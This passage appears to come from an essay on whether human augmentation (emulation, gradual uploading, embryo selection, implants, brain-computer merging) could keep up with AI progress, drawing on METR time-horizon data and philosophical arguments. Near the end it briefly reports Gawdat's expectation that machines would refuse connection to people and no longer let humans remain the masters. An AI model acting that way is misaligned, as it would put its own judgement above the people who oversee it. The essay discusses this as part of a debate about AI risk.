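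Today's brain-sized simulations run much slower than a real brain. Lu's simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower, so a year of thought would have taken it at least 65 years. To think a thousand times faster than a brain, it would have to run 65,000 to 119,000 times faster than it did. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the processing power of leading hardware has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of the links that carry data between chips has grown only 1.4 times over the same interval. At those rates, the same number of chips would reach the required speed in about 20 years if processing power were the only limit, or almost 70 if the links were the limit. Engineers could shorten both periods with more efficient programs, for example by updating a neuron only when a signal arrives.

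Copying an emulation would be quick. A network link that carries 100 billion bits per second could transfer the contents of its memory in one to two and a half days, and the copy would have all the original's skills. But each copy would need tens of thousands of chips of its own, and copies that later learned different things couldn't easily combine what they knew.

### Why a faster copy isn't a better thinker

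An emulation would have the same architecture as the brain it was copied from. It would have more time to work through a problem, but if the person could think about only a handful of variables at once, the emulation would have the same limit. In Vinge's terms, it would be weakly superhuman. It would have to be changed to think in ways the person never could.

Copying a brain requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs. Improving the brain on purpose also requires knowing how billions of neurons together produce a good idea. Similarly, someone can copy a poem in a language they don't understand but has little hope of improving it.

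Trial and error could replace some of this understanding. Researchers could save an emulation, change one thing, test the result, and restore the saved version if the change made it worse. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, they could observe five years of the altered mind's life in less than two days. Some changes would also be easier to try than in a living brain. Programmers could add neurons without making signals travel further, so slow fibres would not limit the emulation's size as they do a biological brain's.

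After all, evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything, but it took an enormous number of generations and discarded most of its harmful changes through death. If emulations are conscious, somebody would undergo every failed experiment. Tests might also miss subtle damage to a person's judgement or character, which researchers might then copy many times.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

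Emulating a person's brain augments that person only if they survive as the emulation. Suppose a future scanner could read a brain without harming it. The patient would be no smarter than before, while an emulation with the same memories would think much faster in a computer. The emulation would seem to be a different person, and it's hard to see how destroying the patient's brain would change this.

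Gradual replacement is meant to avoid the problem. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1 percent of a man's brain every month with circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did, while the man, Dave, goes on living as usual. If he survives each month's operation, he must still be Dave after 100 months, when none of his biological brain is left. Chalmers writes that he would happily choose gradual uploading over life in a comparatively slow biological brain.

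In a 1995 paper, Chalmers argued that such a person would also stay conscious. If consciousness disappeared, it would do so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between full experience and none. With a gradual loss, Dave would at some point have only a faint experience of pain or colour, yet he would reason normally and sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, and some blind patients insist that they can see. But these patients have brain damage that affects their thinking, while Dave's thinking would be intact.

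The argument about identity is less secure, because many harmless steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing every grain doesn't. A critic who thinks Dave dies during the process has to accept either that Dave dies in a particular month without anyone noticing, or that survival is a matter of degree. Derek Parfit took the second position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters is the continuation of a person's memories and character, and that this could be worth having even if the result isn't strictly the same person. On his view, a copy made from a scan might be about as good as ordinary survival.

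Susan Schneider, another philosopher, is much more doubtful in *Artificial You* (2019). Many believers in uploading think a person is a pattern of information, which would survive a move to new hardware. Schneider replies that two computers could run the same pattern at once, producing two people. The original can't be identical to both, so having the right pattern isn't enough to be that person. Gradual replacement avoids this objection as long as nobody makes a second copy. But she also thinks we don't yet know whether chips can support consciousness. She suggests replacing a small part of a living brain with a chip and asking the patient whether anything is missing. This might expose a bad chip, but a patient whose chip reproduced the old tissue's signals perfectly would give the same answer whether or not anything had been lost.

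Gradual replacement would also be far harder than scanning a dead brain. Doctors who replaced 1 percent a month would have to measure and replace about 330 neurons every second without disturbing the rest. The new circuits would have to exchange signals with living neurons, so they would need to run at biological speed until almost the whole brain had been replaced, and Dave would gain almost no speed for most of the eight years. If his doctors replaced everything in a minute, the procedure would look much more like destroying his brain and starting a copy, and defenders of gradual replacement would have to explain why the pace matters.

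Even if Dave survived the replacement, he would still think like a human, and closing a large gap with AI might require big changes to his mind. Schneider objects that people who think a person is a pattern can't say which changes to the pattern the person would survive. Most of us regard a baby and the adult it becomes as the same person, even though the adult has far greater abilities, which is some reassurance. But growing up changes people in ways that others can recognise, and nobody knows whether they could recognise the changes in a mind altered to match a superintelligence.

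If Dave survives all of this, a once-ordinary person would have closed the gap with AI. If he doesn't, Dave would be dead, and a machine modelled on a human would have closed it instead. Some people might welcome such a successor as they would a gifted child, but a child's abilities don't make its parents more able. Either way, people who kept their biological brains would be as far behind as before.

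## Whether augmentation could keep up with improving AI

On any scale that measures both people and AI, the gap between them shrinks only while people improve faster than AI. Even if parents in every generation chose the best of ten embryos and gained the 7 IQ points that Nucleus estimates, the average would rise by only a quarter of a point a year, assuming 28 years between generations. That is slightly slower than the Flynn effect. No drug or implant has steadily improved healthy people's abilities either, so for the next few decades we can treat augmentation as a one-time gain.

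### What a one-time gain buys

While AI keeps improving, a one-time gain can only buy people a delay, equal to the gain divided by AI's rate of progress. If AI doubles on some measure every *t* months, and augmentation multiplies people's performance on that measure by *g*, then

$$\text{delay} = t \times \log_2 g\ \text{months.}$$

METR's time horizons can be used to compare human speedups with AI progress, because they measure a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. If augmentation made everyone work twice as fast, an eight-hour task would take four hours, and every AI's horizon would be half as long when measured in the new working time. With horizons doubling every four months, AI would make up the loss in that time.

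| People become faster by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every four months | Delay if they double every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 years | 5 years |

Even a billionfold gain in speed would delay AI's catching up by only ten years. The table overstates the benefit of augmentation, because some of the faster people would work on AI and shorten the delay. On the other hand, its figures depend on horizons continuing to grow at a constant rate far beyond anything METR has measured.

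### How fast AI is improving

Several estimates from 2026 have AI time horizons doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that figure for METR's original chart, though METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rises by 14 to 15 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at an 80 percent success rate, so 15 points a year also means a doubling every four months. If people could somehow gain 24 points, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that would offset about 20 months of this progress.

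Recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that by early March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

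It is also unclear what a horizon of months would mean. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects require people to work together. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an updated set of tests. According to Newsroom America, progress on some abilities was still exponential, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The four-month figure therefore describes work that a computer can check, and progress in judgement may be slower.

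AI progress could also be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the factor was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain. If AI progress in general doubled its pace, any delay that augmentation could provide would be half as long.

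Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. One doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, which would require each improvement in AI to keep bringing the next one sooner. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months but wasn't confident about that.

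There is evidence on the other side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very rapid progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration was the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but compute is only one of those inputs.

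Naam relies most on records of real work. Inside OpenAI, AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the length of real tasks agents could complete at this success rate inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

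At lower success rates, though, OpenAI's agents improved quickly. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Since they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could do with a given chance of success more than doubled in those seven months, assuming the mix of tasks stayed similar.

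Whether AI doubles every four months or every year matters less here than it does for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because even the slower rate would add twenty doublings in the time it takes one child to grow up.

### How long each method takes

An embryo that parents select today will be a young adult in about twenty years, and most researchers do their best work later than that. In twenty years at the four-month rate, AI's horizon would double sixty times. That would turn a horizon of 16 hours into one of about two quadrillion years, so the trend will certainly end before then. But it could end long after AI has passed the best human researchers. The stronger methods, such as assembling a genome from the best chromosomes, would take even longer because biologists still have to invent them.

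Implants avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but they need years of trials. Surgeons first put a Neuralink device into a person in January 2024, and almost three years later the company is still testing it on people with severe disabilities. Cochlear implants took 23 years to go from the first operations in 1961 to approval for sale in the United States. Regulators may accept the risks of brain surgery for someone who can't move or speak, but a healthy volunteer has much more to lose, and current devices would give them no advantage over a keyboard.

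Nobody can predict when emulation will be possible. Its one advantage over the other methods is that an emulated person would become faster with every new generation of computers. If the processing power of leading hardware keeps tripling every two years, it will double about every 15 months. But AI runs on the same hardware and also benefits from better training methods, so an emulation that gained only speed would still fall behind.

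Some forecasters think there is hardly any time left. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems likely in 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, a child conceived today will still be too young to talk when it happens. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by 2027 at somewhat under half.

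### Cyborg horses and merged minds

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" in the If Anyone Builds It supplement on whether enhanced people could keep pace with AI. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. They argue that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but that nobody would have built one before the racing car or around the same time, even with a head start of up to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

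The comparison reflects a real constraint, since anyone improving a horse has to keep the rest of the animal alive, while a car maker can choose the engine, the fuel and the wheels. Surgeons augmenting a person also have to keep the patient alive, whereas AI developers can delete a failed model and train another. The analogy doesn't show how much this constraint limits augmentation, so the time the actual methods take is better evidence.

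Kurzweil would reply that the comparison with horses fails because people and AI will be one system. In theory, merging easily satisfies the rate condition. Suppose a brain with fixed capacity *B* is connected to a machine with capacity *M*, which doubles every year. The merged person has *B* + *M* and an unconnected machine has *M*, so the person always stays slightly ahead. When the machine is a thousand times as capable as the brain, the lead is 0.1 percent. This assumes that merged people get the newest AI as soon as anyone else does, and that the connection doesn't slow the machine down. If the machine has to wait for the brain even occasionally, the merged person will fall behind a machine that doesn't. Even if the merged person keeps up, the added capacity is all in the machine, just as buying a car in 1908 let a rider travel faster without making him any faster on foot.

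Gawdat expects machines to refuse the connection. In the Thought Economics interview, he adds that the idea of merging naively assumes people will remain the masters. He hopes instead that machines will learn to care about people from how people behave, as children do. His objection applies only once an AI can refuse the connection, because until then its developers decide what it connects to.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that people need enhancement whether or not it is easy. Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* describes his call for a "crash program" in brain technology, which he hoped would let people acquire skills and facts without trying. The article's author, John Horgan, objected that nobody had worked out the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories and decisions. Koch had once told him there might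 be no universal code. Speech implants have since worked without such a code, but loading a skill would be much harder. Koch may well be right that people need enhancement, but that doesn't show the technology will arrive in time.

### Whether AI could speed up augmentation

To keep up with AI, augmentation would have to accelerate more than AI research does. AI can help biologists as well as programmers, so it may speed up augmentation, but probably not by enough, because children take years to grow up. Suppose a method needs ten years of research, followed by twenty years for the children to grow up. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 21. Infinitely fast research would save only one more year. In AI development, the main wait is for training runs, which take weeks or months, and agents can already do some of the work around them. OpenAI reports that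 its agents succeed on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involve launching them.

Methods for adults would benefit more. If AI compressed fifty years of biology into five, as Amodei thinks possible, a treatment that was fifty years away might arrive in five. At the four-month rate, AI would double 15 times in those five years, so the treatment would have to make people about 33,000 times faster just to restore today's gap.

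Discoveries about the brain could also help AI directly. Yudkowsky and Soares worry in a footnote that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might benefit from a partial understanding before biologists could complete the work. Developers can test a rough idea on a model the same day, without the safety checks doctors need before trying it on people.

A superintelligence might find a safe treatment for adults much sooner than people could. But by then it would already be far ahead of people, and they would depend on it or its owners to share the treatment.

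### If AI stops or slows down

Augmentation has much better prospects if AI stops improving at a low enough level. The physical limits of computing are too high to cause this, since they would allow a machine running on the brain's 20 watts to do millions of times the brain's computation. AI could conceivably stall near human level in work that nobody can check automatically, where models have to learn from people's examples and opinions. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks fit this idea, although they show only where models are now. If AI did stall there, children with an IQ of 180 might surpass it in judgement, even though they would take decades to arrive.

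Governments or companies could also stop AI deliberately. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and asked for an extra year or two. That might be enough to improve safety tests or complete an implant trial, but a child conceived at the start of a two-year delay would be only 15 months old when it ended. Slowing AI without stopping it isn't enough either. If horizons doubled every 16 months instead of every four, they would still double 15 times in twenty years.

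A pause long enough for biological augmentation would therefore have to last at least twenty years, and longer for any method that biologists haven't yet invented. It would also have to cover hardware development, not just training. If hardware kept tripling in power every two years, the same number of chips would be 59,000 times as powerful after twenty years, and developers could use them all on the day the pause ended. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause to last until alignment and security are in a much better state. That condition suits augmentation better than a fixed date, which could arrive before the augmented children have grown up.

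### Smart enough to make AI safe

Yudkowsky and Soares support augmentation even though they think it can't keep up with improving AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?* sets the much smaller goal of producing researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. These researchers would try to solve the alignment problem, which means making an AI reliably pursue what people intend, rather than compete with a superintelligence. The problem would stay roughly the same while they prepared, as long as nobody built a superintelligence in the meantime.

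Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often convinced they were close to making gold. In most fields, researchers eventually discover and correct such mistakes, but the first mistake with a superintelligence could be fatal. People slightly more able than Einstein might notice their own biases and become much better at knowing when an idea will work.

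The alchemists are an awkward example because Isaac Newton, one of the ablest people who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that researchers therefore need to be abler than Newton. But a polygenic score for IQ predicts test results, and no one has shown that selecting for it would produce people who are better at recognising their own errors.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the plan also depends on halting AI development, because the new researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem and couldn't win a race against the rest of the industry. They recommend exploring other approaches besides augmentation during the halt. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that smarter people might negotiate better treaties, and that faster progress in medicine and science would leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

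More able people could also make the danger worse by joining AI companies. Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt (2025) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, replies that if society turns more intelligence into more danger, solving that problem also takes intelligent people. He also thinks that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI. Since the present level is unlikely to be the safest, he concludes that raising it would probably help. His premise about lowering intelligence is doubtful, because less able researchers would presumably take longer to build a superintelligence. The extra time would be valuable if, as he believes, building one now would kill everyone.

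His argument about access is stronger. If only a few people can use an enhancement technology, they may escape everybody else's control, whereas wide access also strengthens the majority that restrains them. Embryo selection starts with narrow access, because it requires IVF and an expensive test. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced team. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and place them in a well-designed institution. This is possible with adult volunteers, but nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* Benson-Tilsen considers changes to eggs, sperm and embryos the most feasible way to raise intelligence strongly.

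Different people would also bear the medical risks. An adult can weigh the dangers of an implant, including the risk of hacking, and can refuse the operation. A child with an altered genome has no such choice and would live with any mistake. Parents and governments might also expect these children to spend their lives on a problem other people had created. The children would have the same right as anyone else to choose other work, such as music, and a plan that relied on their help would have to allow for that.
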